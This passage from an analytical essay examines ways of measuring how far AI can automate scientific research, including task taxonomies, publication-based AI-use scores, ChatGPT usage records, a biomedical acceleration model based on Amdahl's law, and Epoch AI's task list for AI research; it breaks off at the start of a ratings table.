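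Individual projects often kept some role for human scientists, but together, according to the study, they amounted to a blueprint for automating all of science. The tasks fell into three areas of expertise: insight, such as generating hypotheses and recognising patterns; embodied knowledge, meaning skill with experimental procedures; and judgment about scientific claims. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus the Scientist*, Williams (2015) describes an older example of the approach, DARPA's Big Mechanism, a $45 million programme to build software that would read journal papers and extract enough information to design hypotheses and the next experiments.

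Counting tasks across projects can reveal automation that assessing each project separately may miss. If one project automates hypothesis generation and leaves the experiments to people, while another does the reverse, both still need a scientist, even though machines now cover both tasks. But the two can be combined into one fully automated project only if the output of one fits the input of the other, which is unlikely when one concerns proteins and the other concerns alloys.

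The interviews are better evidence of the projects' aims than of their achievements, and the study itself says that full automation faces serious technical and institutional obstacles. In DARPA's podcast *Science 2.0* (2020), three of the programme managers involved discussed whether AI tools were converging on an "artificial science" toolset. The scientists who would use such tools may want something other than full automation. Douglas (2025) interviewed researchers in five fields, from synthetic biology to conservation, and they stressed the importance of keeping a human in the loop.

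The study also found that the projects were changing scientific practice to suit machines, for example by introducing standard vocabularies and machine-readable data formats. This complicates the idea of a fixed task list. If biologists and chemists adopt the same formats, tasks that used to differ between their fields may become more alike. Some of the similarity that a task count depends on would then come from the automation it is supposed to measure.

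### The compound-task problem

One task label often covers several steps of very different difficulty. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) calls this the compound-task problem and illustrates it with diagnosing and repairing a heating system. The diagnosis takes more judgment than the repair but can be done entirely on a computer, whereas the repair requires manual work in an awkward, unpredictable space. Anyone who gives the whole task one score has to guess how much weight each part should get, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that different AI models weighted the parts differently.

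They therefore used O\*NET's more detailed work activities to split 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units. Three AI models rated each unit separately for the thinking it demands, its physical difficulty and the rules that restrict it. For example, one O\*NET task has chiropractors diagnose patients by reading their histories, questioning and examining them, and interpreting x-rays. The split separates reading the histories, which needs moderate judgment and no handling of the patient, from the physical examination, which needs expert judgment, skilled hands and a licence.

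Splitting tasks has limited benefit. The new total is only 27% higher than the old one, so at least 73% of the tasks must have stayed whole. The smaller units can also be ambiguous. In the heating example, diagnosis is purely digital, but raters gave the chiropractor's "diagnose medical conditions" the same rating for physical difficulty as the examination, presumably because they thought diagnosis included the examination.

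The six research tasks each combine far more activities than this. "Execution" at Cedar Creek included sowing seed, mowing plots, identifying plants and recording how much ground each species covered. If AI could do only the recording, one rater might call execution partly automated and another might say nothing important had changed, and both would be accurate.

### Two projects under six labels

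Jones compares his economics project, which uses US Census data, with a project in which biologists start from a mutation that causes cancer and design a drug to treat it. He does not sort the steps of either project under the six common labels, though one could try.

| Label | Economics with Census data | Cancer drug |
|---|---|---|
| Literature synthesis | No step named | No step named |
| Hypothesis generation | Conceive a research question | Identify a cancer-causing mutation and the protein it affects |
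| Experiment design | Devise a statistical strategy | Plan how to test compounds for potency and side effects |
| Execution | Learn how the databases are organised; write and run code | Image the protein; measure its chemical modifications; test compounds in cells, animals and people |
| Analysis | Assess the main findings and check their robustness | Work out the protein's structure and function; compare compounds |
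| Writing | No step named | No step named |
| No clear label | Get Census approval; gain access to a data centre; complete the disclosure process | Find a compound that disrupts the cancer's pathway |

Steps that share a label have little in common. "Execution" is mostly programming for the economists, since the government has already collected the data. For the biologists it includes cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and eventually trials in patients. An AI system that could do all of the economists' execution might be unable to do any of the biologists'. The hypotheses also differ, because the economists may begin with a question about people's behaviour while the biologists need a physical target for a drug.

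In the drug project, finding a compound is hard to classify. It could be hypothesis generation, if a chemist proposes a molecule, or execution, if a laboratory screens thousands of them. Jones names no steps for literature synthesis or writing, but the projects may overlap most there, because both teams have to read earlier papers and write one of their own. Agreement between the two fields on those tasks would be weak evidence about the work in between.

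### The granularity dilemma

The proposal to count tasks faces a dilemma over how finely to divide the work. Coarse tasks are common to all fields but too vague to test without details from one of them, while tasks specific enough to test usually belong to a single field.

*AutoResearch AI* divides research in every science, from mathematics to medicine, into the same five coarse stages. It concludes that the practical ceiling on automation depends strongly on the field. The ceiling is higher where a computer can run the work and check the result quickly, and lower where the work involves physical experiments, slow validation or ethical constraints. Measures of automation based on such coarse stages therefore still need to be separated by field.

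PaperBench is an example of the fine-grained approach. It tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and Jones notes that it divides the work into 8,316 individually gradable tasks, more than 400 per paper. A result at this level is clear, but it isn't direct evidence of whether the same system could interpret an image of a frozen protein. Lists made for one field, such as the nine tasks in biomedicine or Epoch AI's list for AI research, gain precision in the same way and have the same limitation.

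Medium-sized tasks might still be both shared and testable. *A Survey of AI Scientists* proposes building research systems from reusable modules, including causal inference, statistical testing and data visualization, each with a defined input and output. One task of this size is checking whether a result survives different statistical assumptions. Jones's economists do this explicitly, and the biologists would have reason to do it when they compare treated cells with untreated ones. To test a system on this task, an evaluator could supply a dataset and a finding, and an expert could mark the answer. "Analysis" is too broad for such a test, and running one particular regression is too narrow to matter to both teams.

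Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, offer a way to find tasks of this size. They split O\*NET's tasks into 15,989 "atomic" activities, each named by a verb and an object, and arranged them in a hierarchy under 1,113 more general ones. For example, "select method" includes choosing a staining method to tell chromosome pairs apart, and would also cover an economist's choice between two regression techniques. They assume that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do the specialised versions too, with some exceptions. AI is good at writing, for instance, but less suited to deeply personal love letters. If the assumption holds in research, testing AI on "select method" in a few fields would help predict how well it would do in others.

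Data from Cai and colleagues give only limited support to the assumption that AI's use in a general activity predicts its use in the specialised ones beneath it. They placed 13,275 AI applications on a tree of activities. In one branch of 222 activities for creating information, 99 had at least one application and 123 had none. Closely related activities can therefore differ in whether they have any applications, though this does not refute the assumption, because the activities without any may simply be unprofitable. The score for a general activity also includes the applications found for the specialised activities beneath it, so it cannot serve as an independent test of whether the general predicts the specific.

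Middling tasks look most promising for work with data and text, where two fields can receive the same kind of input. They are harder to find for physical work, because a task broad enough to include both imaging a protein and sowing a grassland would be about as vague as "execution". A list of middling tasks might cover most of Jones's economics project but much less of the drug project, and the rest would need tasks specific to one field.

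## Tasks found in papers and usage records: where AI is used across fields

Researchers can extract a list of research tasks from existing records instead of writing it by hand. Scientists name some of their tasks in their papers, and AI companies log what scientists ask their models to do. These records cover many fields, so they can show whether fields look more alike when compared by task.

### Counting AI phrases

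*Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research* (Gao and Wang, 2024) covers 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019. They come from the Microsoft Academic Graph, which sorts papers into 19 disciplines, such as biology, and 292 narrower subfields. Gao and Wang added 7.1 million US patents and scored each field on how much it already used AI and how much it might benefit from it.

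The first score, direct AI use, depends on how often papers mention AI methods. Gao and Wang took the papers in five AI subfields, such as machine learning and computer vision, and extracted phrases of two or three words from the titles and abstracts, such as "deep learning". They calculated how often each phrase occurred per AI paper, and how often it occurred per paper in every other field. They then multiplied the two frequencies for each phrase and added up the results:

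direct use = Σ (mentions per paper in the field × mentions per AI paper)

If "deep learning" occurs 10 times per hundred papers in a field and 15 times per hundred AI papers, it adds 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%, to the field's score. The score for computer science rose from 0.5% in 2000 to 1.3% in 2019. These scores are useful only for comparing fields and years, and don't measure the share of papers that used AI.

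Scores also rose in physics, biology, economics and many other disciplines, with a sharp increase after 2015. To estimate how much of this came from new AI methods, Gao and Wang recalculated the 2019 scores with the AI phrases and their frequencies frozen at 2015. The original scores were 22% higher than the frozen ones on average, and 37% in computer science. They conclude that the sciences benefit from the newest AI advances. Some of the difference could also have arisen without any change in the other fields, because a phrase that becomes more common in AI research gets more weight in every field's scores.

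Papers that contained AI phrases were on average 1.8 times as likely as other papers to be among the most cited 5% in their field and year. The ratio was above 1 in 18 of the 19 disciplines, and it tended to be higher in fields that used less AI. AI may be especially valuable in those fields, or the first people to bring a new method into a field may attract attention whatever they find.

A paper can also mention AI without using it. In 2019, "artificial intelligence" was among the five most common AI phrases in economics. Biology's top five were all either specific methods, such as "random forest", or the broader area, "machine learning". Some of the economics papers were probably about AI's effect on jobs or markets. Gao and Wang acknowledge that the same phrase can mean different things in different contexts.

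### Matching verbs and nouns

The second score, potential AI benefit, is closer to a measure of tasks. Gao and Wang used software to extract pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "detect object" or "learn representation", from the titles of AI papers and AI patents. They treated these pairs as a list of what AI can do. Pairs from the titles of a field's papers served as a list of what that field does. They gave less weight to pairs that are common everywhere and calculated how far the two lists overlap:

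potential benefit = Σ (field's share × AI's share) ÷ Σ (AI's share × AI's share)

The invented figures below show how this works for two fields, without the adjustment for common pairs. Each column gives the share of all pairs found in that group's titles.

| Pair | AI | Protein research | Grassland ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect object | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict structure | 30% | 40% | 0% |
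| Analyse data | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Purify protein | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Restore grassland | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Protein research shares two pairs with AI, so their overlap is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.16. AI's overlap with itself is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so protein research scores 0.16 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.42. Grassland ecology shares only "analyse data" and scores 0.04 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.11. The adjustment would lower grassland ecology's score further, since people analyse data in every field.

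These scores give most weight to the tasks that AI researchers write about most, whether or not AI does them well, so they don't measure the share of a field's tasks that AI can do. If every title in a third field contained "detect object", that field would score 0.50 ÷ 0.38, or 1.3, which is impossible for a share. A task in the title of an AI paper is evidence only that somebody worked on it. Researchers often publish many papers on a problem because nobody has solved it, and they may lose interest once a machine does the task reliably.

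In biology, the "biological system" subfield scored highest, and it ranked seventh among all subfields outside computer science. Some of its common tasks, such as "extract feature" and "improve prediction", matched those in AI titles. Gao and Wang point out that the database puts the paper on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structure, in the same subfield. That is encouraging for their method, but it is weak confirmation because they could have found a famous success in any of 292 subfields.

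### Smaller gaps in the same order

Gao and Wang found that disciplines differ considerably in direct AI use, but that differences in potential benefit are "relatively small". In their charts, direct use outside computer science varies by a factor of roughly 100, from art and history at the bottom to mathematics and engineering at the top, while potential benefit varies by a factor closer to 10. Disciplines therefore seem to differ much less when compared by the tasks researchers describe than by the methods they mention.

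Word choice may explain part of that. The first score uses technical phrases that historians rarely have reason to write, while the second uses ordinary verbs and nouns that could appear in any field. "Analyse data", one of the AI capabilities that Gao and Wang tracked, is about as vague as the "analysis" entry in a list of six research tasks. Their discount for common pairs may not fully correct for such general terms. Even a tenfold difference makes it hard to describe all of science with one number.

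Subfields ranked much the same on both scores. Their percentile ranks had a correlation of 0.89, and in almost half of the disciplines the same three subfields ranked highest on both. The scores are not fully independent, because some papers affect both. When a biology paper also counts as an AI paper, its title adds the same task to biology's list and to AI's. Even so, the scores show little sign of fields that were slow to adopt AI even though their tasks suited it well.

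Scores also varied widely within disciplines. Medicine as a whole was not among the highest-scoring disciplines, but nuclear medicine, which uses radioactive substances for imaging and treatment, had the highest potential benefit of any subfield outside computer science. Remote sensing came fifth. An ecologist who maps grassland from satellite images may therefore have more in common with someone who reads medical scans than with a colleague who sows plots. Autor found a similar overlap between office clerks and machine operators.

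### Work that never reaches a title

Scientists usually choose a title that describes the aim or result of their work. A paper about the Cedar Creek experiment might have "restore grassland" in its title, but not the twelve years of mowing and plant counts. Titles also leave out failed experiments and much of the work that task lists omit, such as training students. If a team spends a year preparing samples and a week analysing the images, the paper's title may mention only the images. The field would then look better suited to AI than the team's working hours suggest.

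Gao and Wang note the opposite error, that they may have underestimated AI's benefits because it may automate routine research tasks that their method cannot detect. It is hard to know which error is larger in a given field without a record of how long the unlisted work takes.

The data end in 2019, before large language models became common research tools. Many of the AI capabilities on the list were specialised, such as tracking objects or estimating poses in images. Models that can also read papers, write code and draft text might help a historian as much as an engineer, which would narrow the gaps between fields. Repeating the study with recent papers would test this.

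A field's use of AI also depends on what its researchers have learned and whom they work with. Gao and Wang examined 4.2 million university course syllabuses and measured how much of the assigned reading was about AI. Outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, the correlation between a field's AI reading and its potential benefit from AI was only 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero. Many researchers therefore relied on collaborators, and computer scientists and experts in the field co-wrote about a third of the AI papers outside computer science. In engineering, that share rose from 21% in 1990 to 44% in 2019. Two fields with the same tasks could adopt AI at different speeds because researchers in one have more computer scientists to work with.

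Disciplines with more women, or with more people from ethnic groups that are underrepresented in science, also had lower scores for both AI use and potential benefit. These are averages for whole disciplines, so they can't show whether women use AI less than men who do the same work.

### Reasons to keep people involved

Even where AI can do a task, the people who run a project may prefer not to use it. *When the public does science* (Sauermann, 2025) discusses this in crowd science, where members of the public help with research. Volunteers label pictures of galaxies for Galaxy Zoo, record wildlife for eBird and solve protein-folding puzzles in the online game Foldit.

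According to Sauermann, AI replaces people in routine digital tasks, such as transcribing text or classifying common images, which frees them to work on new or unusual cases. In other tasks, it supports people by supplying background information, suggesting first ideas or helping them brainstorm. This resembles the distinction Autor and colleagues drew in 2003 between rule-based work and non-routine problem-solving, although computers at that time could not classify photographs of galaxies.

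Automating a task may not reduce the demand for volunteers. Sauermann notes that the work is often endless, and that AI trained on people's labels can process far more images. If a project automated 90% of its classifications but classified ten times as many galaxies, it could still need as many hours of human work as before, which a count of automated tasks would not show.

In research with Max Koehler, a doctoral candidate, Sauermann has observed that whether projects adopt AI depends on their organisers' goals as well as on cost and capability. Some goals, such as providing jobs, helping participants learn or building trust in science, require people to take an active part. One project might therefore use software to classify its images while another with access to the same software asks schoolchildren to do it. Sauermann's article does not quantify this effect.

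Public participation is often part of the purpose of crowd science. University research is similarly meant to train students, so a supervisor may ask a doctoral student to do an analysis that AI could finish in minutes. If some fields value such training more than others, their use of AI will differ, even for tasks that AI does equally well in all of them.

### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Records from AI companies are more recent than Gao and Wang's papers, and they include work that never leads to a publication. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) draws on a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2025. It counts a message as advanced if the message is research-oriented and would take graduate-level expertise to answer. Average weekly messages on advanced topics in mathematics and the hard sciences rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025.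 By January 2026, nearly 1.3 million people a week were sending them. Some of these people were students or engineers. The figures exclude the social sciences and humanities.

OpenAI lists coding, data analysis, mathematical reasoning and literature review as the main research tasks. The scientists in its analysis sent about 3.5 times as many messages as typical ChatGPT users and nearly 12 times as many about coding, so coding's share of their messages was more than three times as large. Yet The Mainstream (2026), a news site, reported from the same analysis that most researchers used AI for writing and communication, and that fewer used it for advanced analysis and calculations. Both could be true, since scientists may differ most from other users in how often they ask about coding, even if they ask for help with writing more often.

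The task figures are also hard to combine with the totals. Dividing 8.4 million messages by 1.3 million users gives about 6.5 advanced messages per person each week. But OpenAI reports that these users sent an average of nine prompts a week for informational overviews alone. Either the task figures include messages on everyday topics, or they describe a smaller group of heavier users, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating how much research time goes to each task.

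The survey in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical team science* asked 28 people who used AI in biomedical research teams which tasks they had used it for.

| Task | Share who had used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or editing emails and messages | 57.1% |
| Drafting or editing papers, grant proposals and abstracts | 46.4% |
| Writing or debugging code for analysis | 39.3% |
| Reviewing literature or background material | 35.7% |
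| Preparing agendas or planning documents | 25.0% |

With so few respondents, the difference between drafting papers and reviewing literature is only three people. The most common use, email, is not among the six research tasks.

These figures don't measure whether the AI gave a good answer. A chemist who gets a correct calculation at once may send one message, while another who has to point out three mistakes sends four. Counting messages therefore makes the less successful exchange look like heavier use. It can also understate use when AI works alone, because an agent may spend a day on an analysis after a single instruction, so the tasks closest to full automation could produce the fewest messages.

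Checking whether differences between fields persist within the same task requires usage data for each task in each field. OpenAI breaks down its figures by discipline and, separately, by task. These breakdowns don't show whether biologists use AI for data analysis as often as physicists do, or whether one group mostly writes code and the other mostly edits papers.

There are theoretical reasons to expect such differences. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into stages and model AI as a tool that helps scientists search through many possible combinations. They argue that the benefits vary between stages, with strong tools for design, such as AlphaFold, and subtler ones for generating questions. They also argue that the benefits vary between fields, contrasting biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where anomalies are scarce. Their model assumes that some tasks require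 human judgment, so it cannot show when AI might take those tasks over.

If they are right, a table of usage by field and task would still show differences between fields and between tasks. But a low figure for a task in physics could mean that AI is bad at the task, that physicists have not tried using it, or that they prefer to do the work themselves. To find out whether AI is bad at the task, researchers would have to give it the same task in several fields and mark its answers.

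## Biomedical research in nine tasks: how much faster could a project go?

Usage records show which tasks scientists bring to AI, but not how much time AI saves them. Konstantin Hebenstreit and five colleagues in Vienna estimated the savings for biomedical research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, which they posted in August 2025 and published in a journal in January 2026. They divided a project into tasks and gave each an acceleration factor, the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Then they worked out how long the whole project would take.

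### One physical task and eight cognitive ones

The nine tasks are knowledge synthesis, hypothesis generation, experiment design, ethics approval and permits, experiment execution, data analysis, interpretation of results, manuscript preparation, and the publication process. Unlike the lists compared earlier, this one includes ethics approval, but it still omits raising money. Hebenstreit and colleagues class experiment execution as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

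"Cognitive" is an odd label for ethics approval and publication, because most of the time they take is spent waiting. In studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review. Treating these tasks as cognitive assumes that better AI will shorten them as much as it shortens data analysis, which can happen only if committees and journals change how they operate.

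### From 20 factors to two scenarios

Hebenstreit and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 for reports of how much time AI or automated laboratories had saved. They found 20 acceleration factors in 16 publications, eight for cognitive tasks and 12 for physical ones. Where a publication gave a range, they plotted the midpoint, so 150–300x became 225x.

Five of the cognitive factors were between 1.3x and 3x, and the other three were between 130x and 225x. The physical factors ran from 1.5x to 100x, with a smaller gap between 4.5x and 20x. Hebenstreit and colleagues based two scenarios on the low and high groups.

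The first scenario uses a factor of 2 for every task and represents the AI of early 2025, so that factor is probably too low for current systems. The second represents AI that could do expert-level research with little or no supervision, and uses 100x for cognitive tasks and 25x for physical ones. These numbers were meant to be cautious. The 100x is below all three of the high cognitive factors, and the 25x is near the bottom of the range of high physical factors.

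Giving all eight cognitive tasks the same factor is a strong assumption. The three high factors come from summarising literature, one type of data analysis, and projects done entirely on a computer. Three of the low factors come from studies outside science, on consulting, professional writing and coding. None of the eight cognitive factors measures hypothesis generation, ethics approval or publication separately.

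### What the factors compare

Some of the speed comparisons are weak. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) built a system that wrote 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes. The articles averaged 1,219 words and took about eight minutes each. To test accuracy, experts who did not know which text came from the machine checked cited statements. They found that sources supported 86% of the system's statements, compared with 71% for the matching Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia articles already existed, so nobody timed how long people took to write them.

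Hebenstreit and colleagues got the factor of 75–300 by comparing those eight minutes with the 10 to 40 hours that Wikipedia editors report spending on an article. The hours come from a 2008 column about people who write featured articles, Wikipedia's highest grade, whereas the gene articles in the experiment only had to be longer than a stub.

BioResearcher, a system that searches the literature, designs a study, and writes and runs the code, has the highest cognitive factor. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *From Intention to Implementation*, tested it on eight unpublished research objectives from a biomedical laboratory, using only computational experiments. On average, 63% of the coding tasks ran successfully. About two-thirds of the failures were minor, such as a missing file path, but someone would still have to fix them. Code that runs can also give a wrong answer.

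Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that a full BioResearcher cycle takes about eight hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people, and call this a 150–300x speedup. That range counts all 168 hours in a week. For people who work 40 hours a week, the speedup is 35–70x, which is below the 100x described as cautious. Calendar time is a reasonable measure of a project's length, but the hours for a Wikipedia article are working hours, so the two speedup factors measure different things.

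Three of the 12 physical factors come from a single experiment. In *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) had AI and laboratory robots search for more heat-tolerant versions of an enzyme. Twenty rounds of testing took just under six months, including a two-and-a-half-month pause for shipping delays. Rapp and colleagues estimated that people would need 6 to 12 months, which makes the robots at most twice as fast. They also estimated that the robots could finish in two months with better planning, or in one to two weeks if they never stopped. The other two factors, 3–6x and 15–50x, come from these hypothetical runs.

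Two more physical factors come from *Efficiency*, a sales page for Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs a laboratory that scientists control remotely. The company advertises that customers get their first publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, about 90 times as fast, and publish a paper in one year instead of 1.96, about twice as fast. It offers the underlying study only on request. If the figures are right, they illustrate that a huge speedup in one step can produce a much smaller one for the whole project. But the speedups may have little to do with AI. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* found few published accounts of AI-driven experiments in such laboratories, where technicians still do the tasks that are too hard to automate.

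The 100x physical factor comes from an anecdote about a doctoral student who repeated years of earlier work in one week on a robotic platform. The Guardian has a similar story about a researcher who used Emerald's laboratory. Repeating work is much easier than doing it for the first time, because the researcher already knows which experiments failed.

Robots also save time by doing many things at once. In one study, an automated system that handled 16 samples in parallel ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so the system was roughly 40 times faster. Working in parallel helps a project that needs hundreds of short experiments far more than one that needs a single long experiment.

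Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these figures describe optimised settings or small parts of a task, and that researchers may be more likely to publish impressive results.

### Time that AI cannot shorten

The model also includes time that stays the same however good the technology is, such as the months a tumour takes to grow. The formula is:

total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + time that cannot be compressed

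Hebenstreit and colleagues apply it to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, and three of the physical months are fixed. With a factor of 2 for everything else, the project takes 19.5 months:

24 ÷ 2 + 9 ÷ 2 + 3 = 19.5

With 100x for cognitive work and 25x for physical work, it takes 3.6 months and is 10 times as fast:

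24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 3.6

The three fixed months were 8% of the original project and are 83% of the accelerated one, so the exact size of the high factors hardly matters. If both were half as large, the project would take 4.2 months and still be 8.6 times as fast as the original. If both were infinite, it would be 12 times as fast.

Changing the fixed time has a much larger effect. If six of the physical months were fixed instead of three, the project would take about 6.5 months and be only 5.6 times as fast. The result therefore depends less on the 100x, which rests on doubtful comparisons, than on the three fixed months, which Hebenstreit and colleagues simply assumed.

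Waiting for committees and reviewers could have an even larger effect. Ethics approval and publication took 22% of the time in the real projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues asked about, equivalent to about eight of the 36 months. If that time could not be shortened, the project would take about 11.5 months and be only three times as fast. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that delays like these set the real pace of research, since revisions can take years and finding willing reviewers can take months.

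Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. The gain from speeding up one part of a system depends on how much of the total time that part takes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to science and also arrives at a limit of roughly 10x. But the two estimates don't support each other, because they rest on opposite assumptions. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, AI speeds up routine work such as running assays, which makes up 90% of the total, and the other 10%, having one insight after another, limits progress. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect thinking to speed up the most and biology to limit progress.

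### Three projects with the same task results

As with the two 100-week projects described earlier, the outcome depends heavily on the task weights. The table adds two invented 36-month projects to the original example. One is entirely cognitive, like most work in number theory. The other, which might be a study of ageing animals, has 12 months of cognitive work, four months of physical work that machines can speed up, and 20 months of waiting.

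| Project | Cognitive months | Compressible physical months | Fixed months | Length at 2x for all tasks | Length at 100x and 25x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24 | 9 | 3 | 19.5 months (1.8x faster) | 3.6 months (10x) |
| All cognitive | 36 | 0 | 0 | 18 months (2x) | 0.36 months (100x) |
| Mostly waiting | 12 | 4 | 20 | 28 months (1.3x) | 20.3 months (1.8x) |

Each scenario applies the same acceleration factors to all three projects. Yet in the second scenario, the all-cognitive project takes about 11 days and the one with long waits takes 20 months. Forecasting for a field from task results therefore requires knowing the field's fixed times as well as its task weights.

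Better AI also widens the gap. The project with long waits takes about 1.6 times as long as the all-cognitive one at 2x, and 56 times as long at the higher factors. If the formula is roughly right, the heterogeneity problem will get worse as AI improves, even if AI improves equally at the same tasks in every field.

However, the fixed times may change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has speculated that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this view flawed, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that simulations will replace some experiments on living things, because they considered it too hard to predict. Sometimes the wait is part of the research question. One researcher they consulted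 had studied the effects of an intervention after three months, and a faster laboratory could not have shortened that wait.

The formula also assumes that people do the tasks one after another. In practice, a biologist may write up one experiment while the cells for the next are growing, and faster writing would then save no time on the project. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect idle periods, which the formula also ignores, to partly offset such overlaps, but they have no data on either. Economic models of complementarity allow for other ways slow tasks hold back fast ones.

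### Eight researchers and their projects

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers how the second scenario would apply to a project each had led or coordinated. Each had published the project between 2020 and 2025 in a prominent journal, such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. The projects took between 36 and 118 months, and the average of 72 months was twice as long as the example. Cognitive tasks took 73% of the time, close to the 67% in the example.

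For each task, the researchers said whether the proposed factor was too high, plausible or too low. The table shows how long the tasks took and how many researchers considered the factor too high.

| Task | Average months | Factor too high |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge synthesis | 2.9 | 5 of 8 |
| Hypothesis generation | 3.8 | 7 of 8 |
| Experiment design | 4.6 | 7 of 7 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 1 of 7 |
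| Experiment execution | 19.9 | 7 of 8 |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 3 of 8 |
| Interpretation of results | 5.9 | 5 of 8 |
| Manuscript preparation | 7.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Publication process | 13.6 | 3 of 8 |

The researchers doubted the speed-up factors most for generating hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. They found a hundredfold speed-up of ethics approval more believable, but the question told them to assume that institutions would adapt. One researcher commented that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' replies "cannot be changed".

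A researcher who called 100x too high may have had 80x or 2x in mind, so the answers don't provide better factors to replace the proposed ones. The researchers had also seen a table of published acceleration factors before answering, which may have made large numbers seem more reasonable.

They also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. The scientific community's ability to absorb new tools was the only one that all eight rated as at least moderate. Two called it moderate, four major and two crucial. The formula has no term for this limit. These ratings are hard to interpret because the scenario assumed that everyone involved, including reviewers and editors, was already using powerful AI. Perhaps the researchers didn't believe that assumption, or were thinking of how many new results their colleagues could take in.

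Researchers' views of biological and physical time limits ranged from insignificant (one researcher) to crucial (three). Fixed times may therefore differ a great deal even within biomedicine. The task weights did differ a great deal, with publication taking one month of a 36-month project and 20 months of an 80-month one. If AI had made every cognitive task 100 times as fast without speeding up the experiments, the eight projects would have been between 2.8 and 5.7 times as fast.

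Eight researchers are too few to establish typical weights for biomedicine, and Hebenstreit and colleagues say they did not aim for statistically general results. One different answer would change a percentage by at least 12.5 points. The eight researchers were estimating how they had divided several years of work, and every project had ended in a prominent paper, so the sample includes no abandoned projects. Nobody asked them how many months of each project were fixed, although the formula depends heavily on that number.

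One of the eight recalled that 12 months of experiments had gone into optimising the wrong thing, and was unsure whether an AI as intelligent as a human but faster would have helped. A robotic laboratory running day and night might make the same mistake sooner and waste more money. An AI that noticed the mistake early could have saved most of those 12 months without doing any of the nine tasks faster.

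## AI research measured task by task: Epoch AI's list and OpenAI's records

The biomedical researchers had to recall how they had divided up several years of work. AI researchers do most of their work on computers that record it, and AI companies have begun to sort those records by task. OpenAI used a list that Epoch AI published in June 2026 as a counterpart to O\*NET for a single kind of research.

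### From 15 tasks to more than sixty

Epoch AI considers computer and information research scientists the closest O\*NET occupation to AI researchers at leading companies. O\*NET describes their work in 15 tasks, which Epoch AI finds far too broad for tracking automation. An agent helps with the first task, analysing problems to develop computing solutions, whether it designs a new training method or fixes a typing error in a script. O\*NET has nothing more precise because its designers set out to map the whole US economy, and did so before large language models existed.

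In 2024 David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, interviewed AI researchers about the automation of their work and divided that work into a few broad activities. Epoch AI's 2026 list has more than sixty tasks in six categories and draws on earlier work, a literature review and brainstorming. The table gives the categories as OpenAI later summarised them, with a rough match to the six common research tasks.

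| Category | What it includes | Nearest common task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Part of hypothesis generation |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Hypothesis generation, experiment design |
| Build | Code and datasets | Execution |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Execution |
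| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, external work | Analysis, probably literature synthesis |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing |

Both lists have six entries, but they divide research differently. Epoch AI splits execution into two categories and has a separate category for deciding what to do, which several of the older lists leave out. "Run" also includes keeping a service working for the public, which few sciences would count as research.

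Each category has subcategories, which contain the individual tasks. "Run", for example, consists of monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service for users reliable. Monitoring runs means watching a model during training or testing, catching problems as they emerge, and correcting the run. This is specific enough to check whether an AI system can do it.

Epoch AI also considered organising the list by stage of model development: pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data; post-training, which shapes its behaviour; and inference, when people use it. It decided against this because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would have appeared under several stages, and others would have fitted none. The argument for measuring science by task instead of by discipline is similar. It holds for model development partly because people at every stage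 write similar code on similar machines.

### When to split a task

Epoch AI split a task when it thought AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions where the work needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do there.

This is a sensible answer to the compound-task problem, but it makes the length of the list depend on a forecast. Someone who expects AI to acquire taste and coding skill at the same time would have less reason to split those tasks.

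The choice also affects the share of tasks counted as automated. Suppose a list has 60 tasks, and AI can do all but the 10 that need taste, which is 83% of the list. Splitting each of those 10 into three would raise the total to 80 and lower the automated share to 63%, although AI's abilities would be unchanged. Weighting each task by the time it takes would remove this effect, because the parts of a split task would share its original weight. Epoch AI's list has ratings but no time weights.

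### Ratings from 0 to 5

Epoch AI rated how far it thought current AI had automated each task. The definitions below are Epoch AI's, but the examples, which are about monitoring a training run, are invented.

| Rating | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
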